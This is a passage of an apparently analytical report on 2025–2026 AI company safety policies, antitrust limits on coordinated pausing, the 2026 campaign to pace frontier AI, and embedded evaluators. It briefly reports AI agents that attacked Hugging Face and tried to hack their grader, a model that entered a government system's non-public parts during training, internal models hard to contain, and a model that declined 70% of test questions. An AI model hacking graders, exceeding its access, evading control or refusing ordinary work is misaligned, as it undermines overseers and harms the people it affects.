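| OpenAI | 83% | 35% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 49% |
| Google (Google DeepMind for the policy) | 77% | 12% |
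| Microsoft | 73% | 25% |
| Amazon | 67% | 21% |
| Meta | 67% | 15% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 23% |
| Cohere | 43% | 7% |

The two studies used different standards, so a company's two scores are not directly comparable. But Google's position shows that a company can publish plenty of safety work without disclosing who could overrule a decision to release a model.

Most of the policies are vague about pausing. Companies write that they "may consider" it, and usually leave the final decision to their executives. Several also tie their standards to what competitors do. In the third version of its policy, Google DeepMind allowed itself to justify a release partly by how little risk it adds compared with competitors' models. Stelling and colleagues warn that such clauses could let standards fall across companies. Suppose two companies take turns releasing models, and each accepts 10% more risk than the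 other's last model. After eight releases, these small increases have more than doubled the accepted risk.

The same revision made Google DeepMind's threshold for automated AI research less precise. The earlier version gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example, but the later one mentions only a substantial acceleration from historical rates, so the company can argue for longer about whether it has crossed the threshold.

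*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) points out that it is also hard to tell whether companies follow their policies. At that time, the most notable promises to commission outside reviews came from Anthropic and G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates. Anthropic has at least published some of its own failures. In 2024 it reported that it had completed one round of tests three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, because rushing made the tests worse. The explanation is reasonable, but the change shows how easily a company can move its own deadlines.

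Laws now make these policies partly enforceable. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own policy. The fine is a weak deterrent, since a company that earns $20 billion a year takes in $1 million every 26 minutes. It may also encourage companies to write vaguer policies, which are harder to violate.

### Why Anthropic stopped promising to pause alone

Anthropic published the first of these policies in September 2023. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's safety procedures fall behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described this as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards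 that kept the risk acceptable.

Stelling and colleagues quote an exception to the old promise, under which Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if a competitor lacked equivalent ones. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall danger publicly and press the US government to act.

Anthropic kept the part of the promise that came due. In May 2025 it activated stricter safeguards against the use of its models for chemical and biological weapons, including software that blocks dangerous requests and answers. That same month it narrowed the matching security standard, which no longer required it to protect models from theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards, not from the few employees who could steal a model.

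The wider promise ended on 24 February 2026. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company separated what it would do regardless of others from what it thought the whole industry should do. Of the industry-wide measures it wrote, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The conditional commitments that replaced the old promise leave a gap:

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
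|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead with a highly capable model | Delay until it can show that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models have strong safety measures | Delay until it matches them |
| A competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could afford | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
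| Competitors are close and at least one has weak safety measures | No promise to delay |

The last row describes the race that advocates of cooperation worry about most. The second promise is also easy to escape, because it requires strong evidence about every competitor. If each of four competitors independently has an 80% chance of providing it, the chance that all four do is only 41%. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate, but this doesn't assure rivals that it will pause.

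Anthropic (2026) said it made the change partly because it had been hard to tell when a model crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the trials finished. This left Anthropic with a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

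The company also cited a political climate that favoured competitiveness over regulation, and safeguards that it could not build alone. The research organisation RAND, for instance, has reported that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". An executive quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

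Critics saw a broken promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that some observers now consider AI companies' safety commitments worthless, and he asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic cannot. The question matters because Anthropic's policy had been a model for others. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of its first version, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that such policies became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

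Anthropic can fairly reply that it had always called the policy a living document and that it changed it openly. Stelling and colleagues contrast its detailed explanation with the unexplained changes at Google DeepMind and xAI. But Anthropic's main reason for the change, that a careful company falls behind if it stops alone, was just as true in 2023. A promise to pause is useful to rivals only if they expect the company to keep it even when doing so puts it at a disadvantage. Anthropic withdrew its promise while, by its own account, the situation it feared had "not yet arisen".

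That moment came in November 2026, less than nine months after the rewrite, when Anthropic announced that it had met the new policy's threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. The day before, as Zinner notes, Anthropic had published its assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The old policy had included a version of this threshold since 2024, and required Anthropic to have safeguards in place before going on. In version 3.0, Anthropic's own plan for this stage includes security research, detailed logs of its AI development and risk reports, but no promise to stop.

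The rewrite strengthened the policy in one respect. Stelling and colleagues had scored all 12 companies zero on whether they let outside assessors publish their findings without interference. In version 3.0, Anthropic promised that outside reviewers of its risk reports could publish anything, including criticism of the company, except confidential information. It has kept this promise at least once, when METR published its review questioning whether the July models were still below the threshold. Anthropic could remove non-public information from the review, but METR could disclose any removals and whether the missing material affected the conclusions.

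Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. It had not promised to do this. Users and rivals can easily see whether a company releases a model, but not whether it keeps training more capable ones or uses them for its own research. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this kind of hidden progress makes pacing hard to sustain. Anthropic's pause is also voluntary at present, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that much depends on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model that looks unsafe.

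### What the companies have done together

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit industry association, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum supports independent safety research and publishes reports on how to put safety policies into practice. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information with each other.

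Felstead found very few public details of how this sharing works. The companies' safety policies give some idea of what they share. Amazon's policy mentions sharing threat patterns and ways to respond to them, and Anthropic promised in an older policy to report worrying capabilities related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But there is no public count of warnings sent or of safeguards that members changed as a result.

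The Forum's six members scored an average of 74% on the White House commitments, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Membership may have helped, since the Forum's reports are partly meant to make such commitments easier to keep. But its members also include the largest AI developers, which have more staff to do and publish safety work. None of the six is Chinese, so the Forum gives American developers no channel to the rivals they most often cite as a reason not to slow down.

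OpenAI and Anthropic are direct competitors, but in 2025 each let the other run in-house safety tests on its models and publish the results. Anthropic reported that some OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were more likely than its own to help with harmful requests. OpenAI reported that Anthropic's models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, which avoided errors but made the models less useful.

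The companies called the exercise a pilot, and Felstead was still using it as an example of such testing in March 2026. It covered only models already public, so the results came too late to affect the decision to release them. A slowdown would depend more on what companies know about each other's unreleased models. Felstead suggests the two companies may have left those out of the tests because they were worried about competition law.

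### What competition law allows

The main US law on agreements between competitors is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually condemn agreements to fix prices, divide markets or limit output without asking whether they do any good. They judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits for competition against the harm. Felstead applies these rules to cooperation on AI safety, including the versions of coordinated pausing that Alaga and Schuett proposed:

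| Conduct | Legal risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Testing each other's models or sharing reports of safety incidents | Low | Courts would probably apply the rule of reason and allow it |
| Pausing alone, without any agreement | Low | Section 1 covers only agreements |
| Exchanging prices, release dates or product plans | Higher | Competitors could use the information to coordinate |
| Letting a shared auditor pause every developer | Uncertain | One company's failed test limits another's output, but an independent auditor with objective tests might persuade a court to apply the rule of reason |
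| Signing a contract to pause or delay releases | High | It resembles an agreement to limit output |
| Pausing because a law requires it | None | Companies may obey a legal requirement |

The law is therefore most lenient towards cooperation that asks the least of companies, and strictest towards a joint slowdown. Under its old promise, for example, OpenAI could probably have lawfully stopped work on its own, but assisting the other project would have required that project's consent, and a court could have seen the result as an agreement to limit output.

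Conditional commitments may partly avoid the antitrust problem. Each company could separately announce that it will pause when its competitors have strong safeguards, without signing anything with them. Courts have refused to treat competitors' unspoken coordination as an agreement. The companies would still have to be careful in private, because discussing when each planned to pause could look like an agreement.

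Uncertainty may discourage companies from cooperating even in ways that a court would allow. The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general and private companies can all bring cases, and private plaintiffs can win three times their losses. Felstead proposes several remedies in the earlier study and in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026), an article for the legal publication Lawfare.

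Felstead's proposal to amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act would do more for pacing than his others. The law already guarantees that courts will judge joint research by the rule of reason, and it lets partners limit damages to the actual loss. But it excludes agreements that restrict output, so Felstead suggests that Congress add a narrow exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger, have a time limit and are open to review.

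Congress could also copy a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyberattacks without breaking competition law. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for sharing information or assistance to reduce the risks of frontier models. It would protect incident reports and joint testing, but it may not protect a promise to delay a release, which is not information and not obviously assistance.

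The two federal agencies could act without Congress. In December 2024 they withdrew their 2000 guidelines on how they would judge cooperation between competitors. Felstead wants a new version that expressly protects safety research. Andrew Ferguson, who voted against the withdrawal, had become chair of the Federal Trade Commission by March 2026, so the agency may be open to the idea. But guidelines would not stop private lawsuits, and a later administration could change them. Companies can also ask the Justice Department for its view of a particular plan before carrying it out.

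These were still proposals when Felstead wrote in March 2026.

### Which promises held

The promises that AI companies kept were mostly easy to keep or useful to them anyway. They dropped or weakened the promises that would have made them fall behind competitors before anyone could see whether they would keep them.

| Promise | Cost of keeping it | Could outsiders check? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
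| Report what models can do | Almost none | Yes | All 16 companies did |
| Publish a safety policy | Low | Yes | 12 of 20 had by November 2025 |
| Protect unreleased models from theft | Moderate | Hardly | Five of 16 companies published any evidence |
| Add safeguards against biological weapons (Anthropic) | Moderate | Partly | Kept in May 2025 |
| Pause if safeguards fall behind (Anthropic) | Possibly the company's lead | Partly | Dropped in February 2026 |
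| Stop competing and assist a rival (OpenAI) | The company's place in the race | No, because the trigger was undefined | Missing from the 2026 principles |

How much a promise burdens a company explains most of this pattern, but precision also seems to help. Anthropic aimed to build, by January 2027, a system that finds weaknesses in the company's safeguards at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met this goal in October 2026. The goal had a deadline and a standard of success, and it did not depend on what competitors did. However, Anthropic judged its own success, and a better testing system improves its products, so the example is weak evidence about promises that go against a company's interests.

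Companies that show restraint can lose less business than they fear. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to give the US government unrestricted military use of its models, and the government told federal agencies to stop using them. The race models predict that a rival will take the business in such a case, and Desmarais reports that OpenAI quickly signed a military contract of its own. But Desmarais also reports that some users boycotted ChatGPT in favour of Anthropic's Claude.

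Anthropic's pause on releases is a harder test, because the company has just sold shares to the public and gives up revenue while the pause lasts. In early December 2026 the pause was only days old, and Anthropic had not bound itself to continue it if a competitor released something better.

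## The 2026 campaign to slow frontier AI and how governments responded

Anthropic's pause on releases came four months into a public campaign for slower AI development. Between July and November 2026, employees and then heads of AI companies called for ways to control the pace, and governments responded with agreements. The campaign is the closest the world has come so far to a real trial of early cooperation. It produced many statements but fewer commitments, and companies made very few changes to what they did.

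### A request for tools

On 28 July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked only that the US government back international work on "technical and governance tools" for controlling how fast automated AI research advances. They named no speed, deadline or institution and made no commitments on behalf of their employers.

This modest wording let people with different views sign. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the world was in a "deadly race" and had to coordinate to slow it down. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about a possible need for coordination. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Common knowledge is valuable in a stag hunt, where a developer that wants to slow down must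 believe that its rivals expect restraint.

The signatories included senior people at directly competing companies, among them Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. After July, each company knew that senior people at the others shared its worries. But most signatories do not decide how fast their companies move. Schulman also wanted companies to start designing coordination mechanisms before the government got involved, which the letter did not call for.

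### Amodei's September essay

In September Amodei went further than the letter and said companies had to slow down. He cited the recent acceleration of AI research and the attack on Hugging Face and other targets by a swarm of OpenAI's agents.

Amodei writes that the agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to hack the system that graded them. Other companies, including Anthropic, had reported similar but milder incidents. Nobody was hurt in this one, and the economic damage was minimal. But Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar motives could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

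On 12 September he proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives embedded evaluators lasting, employee-like access. Anthropic committed to this immediately and asked governments to require it of other companies.
2. Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this needs government support because of legal obstacles.
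3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Only the first step was a promise, and a company can keep it without slowing down. The promise is useful for pacing because it could later let evaluators check whether a company was keeping to an agreed rate.

According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Amodei divided the third step into levels of difficulty. The easiest agreement would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would have countries test models before release, possibly through a global standards body. A speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves would be harder still. Amodei compared this limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each country enough for deterrence, although nobody has identified a level of AI capability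 that would likewise be enough.

He also accepted that if democracies slow down on their own by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will pull ahead. Raschka's estimate that the lead over open-weight models is about three months suggests they might have little room to slow down.

### What the other company heads promised

Within nine hours, the heads of three rival companies had publicly agreed with the essay, as Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, recounts. What they committed to varied much more than what they said:

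| Person | Response to the essay | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" | Accept embedded evaluators |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The direction is correct, but the details need work | None |
| Elon Musk, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | "Dario is right" | None |

Altman's position was the most specific. He welcomed the idea of a federal framework for safety standards, but according to ABC News he said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. That is true of steps a company takes alone, but not of a joint slowdown, which could violate antitrust law. Altman also did not say how much OpenAI would slow down.

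OpenAI postponed its stock-market listing too. Altman told Fortune that the company had too much safety work to do and could do it better while private. But it kept raising money, and at the end of September it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

The statements may have made each company more confident that others would accept a slowdown, but they are weak evidence that any company would carry one out. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, players who did not know where the danger began proposed ambitious targets and then contributed little. AI companies have not even proposed a target, because they have not agreed on what "slow" means.

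### The agreement between Washington and Beijing

Later that month, Xi Jinping visited Washington. The weekend before, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials and focused on setting up a channel for AI incidents. The American side proposed alerts for incidents serious enough to threaten national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

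Late on 25 September, the White House published the results. The two governments would hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November. They would also open an incident channel, a standing line for warning each other of serious AI incidents. The White House called the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, and said both leaders had agreed to use that term. China's official announcement still called it artificial intelligence (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026).

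The public statements do not specify who would staff the channel, which incidents to report or what either side should do after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

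A recent accident shows why a definition matters. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics during an internal training exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If a model did the same to a Chinese ministry, American officials would have to decide whether to warn China, and Chinese officials would have to decide whether to believe it was an accident. Both decisions would probably be easier if the two governments had already agreed on examples of what to report and what evidence to send with a warning.

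Test messages, like those on the 1963 hotline, would show that an AI channel works, but not that either side will use it. A government may be the only one of the two that knows about a dangerous accident at one of its companies, and may not want to admit that the accident happened. It may also not know, because the company has not reported the accident. The channel therefore depends on domestic rules that require companies to tell their own government quickly.

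The dialogue also has political limits. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported during Xi's visit that Xi urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs on AI. A pacing agreement would be a much larger step than the dialogue or the channel.

These modest arrangements could still help. At the same summit, the two governments agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts suggested an effort to make stability more durable (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). In the Intelligence Rising games, the most successful negotiators had built trust over several simulated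 years before they needed a treaty.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Amodei and Musk. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that companies should set up:

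1. Controls during training and deployment monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company acts on them.

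These layers address a weakness in risk governance, on which five of the six signatories scored between 12% and 49% in Stelling and colleagues' comparison of safety policies. A company with a low score, such as Google, would have to change a lot to meet the accord fully.

But none of the layers limits how fast a company can develop more capable models, so an auditor could find every control in order while the company trained its next model as quickly as possible. The auditors' reports also go to each company's own board, so rivals do not learn from them whether the company is holding back. Pacing requires developers to have assurance that their rivals are holding back too, and the accord does little to provide it unless companies agree to share some of the auditors' findings.

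The signatories agreed to meet regularly to work on common standards and accepted that laws might eventually follow. For now the accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks treated the companies' acceptance of responsibility as a success in itself.

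### The Paris Call and the November talks

A wider but looser declaration followed on 9 November. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) notes that the signatories set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States and China, whose companies lead in AI development, did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta. The promise of alerts may be the most useful part of the Paris Call, because an accident at an American company could harm people in countries that the channel between Washington and Beijing does not cover.

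The next day, Bessent set out what the United States wanted from its talks with China. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two countries to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of the technology. China's public summary of the planned dialogue did not list these subjects.

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rules also covered chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. The meeting went ahead, but accounts of what it achieved on AI differ:

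- Trump told NBC that the leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but added that they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).
- Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports.
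- The Chinese account, in Xiong (2026), in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, includes Xi's call for coordination on security risks and for AI to remain under human control. It does not mention an agreement on military decisions.

If Bessent's account is accurate, the two governments have extended their 2024 understanding about nuclear weapons to other uses of force. But he first spoke of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions", and the second phrase would leave out many smaller actions. He also said that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead. On the day of the meeting, Trump said he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it.

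The presidents' meeting was separate from the dialogue. As of 17 November the governments had not announced a date for the dialogue, and by early December neither seems to have reported that it took place. The November talks produced a general statement about guardrails and one about military decisions, but no public definition of an incident and nothing on the pace of development.

### Amodei's outline for a law

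On 30 November, Amodei published a second essay outlining American legislation with five elements: risk assessments, tests and audits of models, embedded evaluators, a speed limit that would stop AI research from becoming fully automated, and pacing more generally. Some of these would turn voluntary practices into legal duties. His proposal would also let the government block risky training. He still opposes a general pause, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable.

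He wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. He also wants companies that obey the rules to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), but calls the safety standards that Anthropic wants others to match "woefully inadequate".

The most concrete proposal for slowing down is a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a much stronger model to help build the next one. Its effect depends on how fast development would otherwise be. Suppose each model has to finish its wait before work on the next begins. The table shows how many generations a developer could then complete in a year:

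| Time needed to build each model | No wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 60 days | 6.1 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| 10 days | 36.5 | 5.2 | 3.7 |

The wait would slow development modestly while each model takes half a year to build, but would firmly limit it if automation cut that time to days. Even a developer that could build a new model instantly would complete about six generations a year with a 60-day wait, or four with a 90-day wait. Lawmakers would not have to predict when self-improvement will take off, because the rule would restrict developers more as they sped up. The wait would also give evaluators time to work. METR's assessment of acceleration at Anthropic took 77 days, which falls within the proposed range.

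The rule could have loopholes. A developer could keep using its older models for research during the wait, so progress would not stop. It could also avoid the wait by improving its models in steps too small to count as "much stronger". Ten successive 10% improvements would make a model about 2.6 times as strong by the law's measure. The law would therefore have to compare each new model with the last one that completed a wait, not with the model just before it.

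Foreign developers pose a larger problem. If American companies waited 60 days before each generation and Chinese companies did not, two waits would delay the Americans by 120 days, more than the 93-day lead in Raschka's estimate. They could lose less ground than that, since followers would have less to copy. Even so, a lasting speed limit would probably need Chinese participation. Amodei hopes to preserve the lead with tighter export controls, which could make that participation harder to get.

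### What binds each party

By early December, none of the commitments in force required anyone to slow down:

| Step | Who is bound | To what | Who checks | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, 28 July | Nobody | It requests government support for pacing tools | Nobody | Does not apply |
| Amodei's first essay, 12 September | Anthropic | Give evaluators employee-like access | The evaluators | Criticism, but no penalty |
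| Altman's response, September | OpenAI | Accept embedded evaluators | Nobody until evaluators begin work | Criticism, but no penalty |
| US-China agreement, 25 September | Both governments | Hold a dialogue and open an incident channel | Each government watches the other | Nothing specified |
| White House accord, 29 September | Six companies | Set up four layers of control | Internal teams, outside auditors and board committees | No legal penalty |
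| Paris Call, 9 November | Six countries and ten companies | Test where appropriate and share incident alerts | No common inspector announced | No penalty announced |
| Shenzhen understanding, 19 November | The US and China, by Bessent's account | Keep humans involved in military decisions | Nobody announced | Nothing announced |
| Amodei's legislative outline, 30 November | Nobody unless Congress passes a law | Assess risks, admit evaluators and observe speed limits | Outside evaluators and the government | The government could block risky training |

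Some steps have value even without penalties. A country that ignored an incident warning would damage its relations with the other country, and a company that expelled its evaluators would attract attention. But these deterrents work only if others find out. They are probably strong enough to make the parties keep a promise to hold meetings or admit visitors, but much too weak to make them give up a lead.

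### Whether development slowed

Development showed no clear sign of slowing after September. On the day companies signed the White House accord, OpenAI launched products designed to make AI more capable and independent, including a new personal assistant. On 9 November, 58 days after Amodei's first essay, Anthropic published results for Claude Fable 5.2. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the model scored 41.3% on a test built from real freelance projects. An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, had scored about 21%.

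Investors also behaved as if no slowdown was coming. Anthropic raised about $81 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, in what the Associated Press called the biggest initial public offering ever. Basu notes that its leaked prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A company can spend new money on safety, but shareholders who invested for rapid growth will make it harder to slow down.

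On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, which they had found hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

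This evidence has limits. Anthropic had probably started training the models it released in November before Amodei called for a slowdown. METR's finding that Anthropic had doubled its rate of improvement mostly concerns the months before September. A real slowdown in training could take longer to appear in public results than the twelve weeks between the first essay and early December. Axios relied on insiders, whose fears do not measure how dangerous the models are.

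A few companies did change their practices. Anthropic began working with embedded evaluators and, at the end of November, paused the general release of new advanced models. OpenAI postponed its listing. These steps concern oversight, releases and finance, and a company can take all of them while training more capable models at full speed. A pause on releases could widen the gap between the models a company has and those its rivals can see. A verified fall in the computing power that companies use for training, or a longer interval before they use a new model for research, would be better evidence that they are slowing development.

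### What moved each actor

The evidence supports only parts of the causal chain that the order of events suggests, in which the letter led to the essay and the essay led to the agreements.

Amodei's campaign took its name from the letter, which he linked to in his essay. He had signed it in July, when he accepted that the world needed tools for pacing, but he attributes his later call for an actual slowdown to the acceleration of AI research and the attack by OpenAI's agents. That explanation fits the timing, though critics who suspect commercial motives would give it less weight, and nobody outside the company can check what persuaded him.

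The essay clearly prompted the statements that followed within hours, but it probably changed the speakers' views much less. Hassabis had said in January that he would support a pause if all competitors were certain to join. Altman gave the interview about OpenAI's listing the day before the essay appeared, so the essay did not cause that decision. Musk had signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, and this time he promised nothing.

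All of them were also under the same political pressure. An Anthropic researcher had just resigned and publicly warned of the danger to humanity. Congressional elections were 51 days away, legislators wanted the House of Representatives to stay in session to deal with AI, and Senator Sanders was pushing for a mandatory pause. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms it did not choose. If so, the companies may have less reason to follow through once the pressure fades.

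Earlier diplomacy better explains the incident channel. A week after the essay, American and Chinese officials were discussing the channel while preparing for an already planned summit. Both governments called the November exchange the "next" one, which suggests that it followed earlier talks. Beijing had also publicly attacked Amodei's proposals. The essay and the incidents may have moved AI up the agenda, but the leaders' regular meetings gave them a place to agree. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) counts Shenzhen as the leaders' third meeting of the year.

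The accord has more than one likely source. Its wording on models that hack other systems came after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed such incidents. Its use of outside evaluators resembles the first step of Amodei's plan. The accord is voluntary, which reflects the White House's dislike of regulation, and Sacks had already dared the companies to act without waiting for the government. The White House adopted the part of Amodei's plan that let development continue at full speed, but not its limits on pace.

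Amodei believes Anthropic can also influence competitors by example, which he calls a "race to the top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the idea, but suspects some candidates praise a practice because they think it will help them get hired. Events in September gave Amodei's view some support. Within days of his promise to admit evaluators, Altman said OpenAI would do the same, and 17 days after the promise six companies had agreed to outside assessments. But this is weak evidence that rivals would also follow Anthropic in holding back releases, because admitting an evaluator requires little sacrifice.

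Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. If the channel came mainly from existing diplomacy, people who want it to work could help more by giving officials a draft definition of an incident than by publishing another appeal. In 1963, negotiators finished the test ban quickly because they could choose from text that had already been drafted.

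## Checking compliance and how long the tools take to build

Negotiators can draft an AI agreement in advance, but each party must be able to tell whether the others are keeping it. The Biological Weapons Convention had no checks on compliance, and other countries took more than 14 years to discover that the Soviet Union was breaking it. Some tools for checking an AI agreement are already in use inside companies, while others are still only designs.

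### What a pacing agreement would have to check

An agreement on the pace of development raises four questions about each developer:

- How much computing power does it use to train new models?
- How capable are the models it has not released, and what does it use them for?
- How much of its AI research do AI systems do?
- Does it run the tests, monitoring and safeguards that it promised?

Large training runs are the easiest to observe from outside because they need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. The other three questions concern software and working habits, which produce little evidence outside the company.

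*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two parts. Inspectors must check that a developer's declared computing is what the developer says it is and that the rules allow it. They must also check that nobody is doing large-scale computing without declaring it. An evaluator inside a company can help a lot with the first part, but cannot rule out a secret project elsewhere in the same country.

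### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. Evaluators who work inside the company can examine all of this.

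Anthropic promised this access on 12 September 2026. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started receiving it. Six METR employees have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face.

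METR publishes its own conclusions, but Anthropic can remove non-public information, and METR can say when Anthropic has done so. In its November assessment, METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some of the removed material was hard even to describe without revealing secrets. METR could not settle every question even with access, because much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

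Rivals therefore receive a conclusion and have to trust the people who reached it. That may be enough for another American company that works with the same evaluators. The Chinese government would probably not accept an American nonprofit's word that American companies were holding back, so an international agreement would need evaluators both sides trust, or checks that do not depend on trust.

Access began only 33 days after Anthropic's promise, but Anthropic and METR had already worked together. METR published its first review of an Anthropic risk report in October 2025, and a METR staff member spent three weeks in March 2026 testing how well Anthropic monitored its AI agents. METR's assessment of acceleration took eleven weeks and came out on 5 November, so it must have begun by late August, before the promise. A developer and an evaluator who had never worked together would probably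 need much longer.

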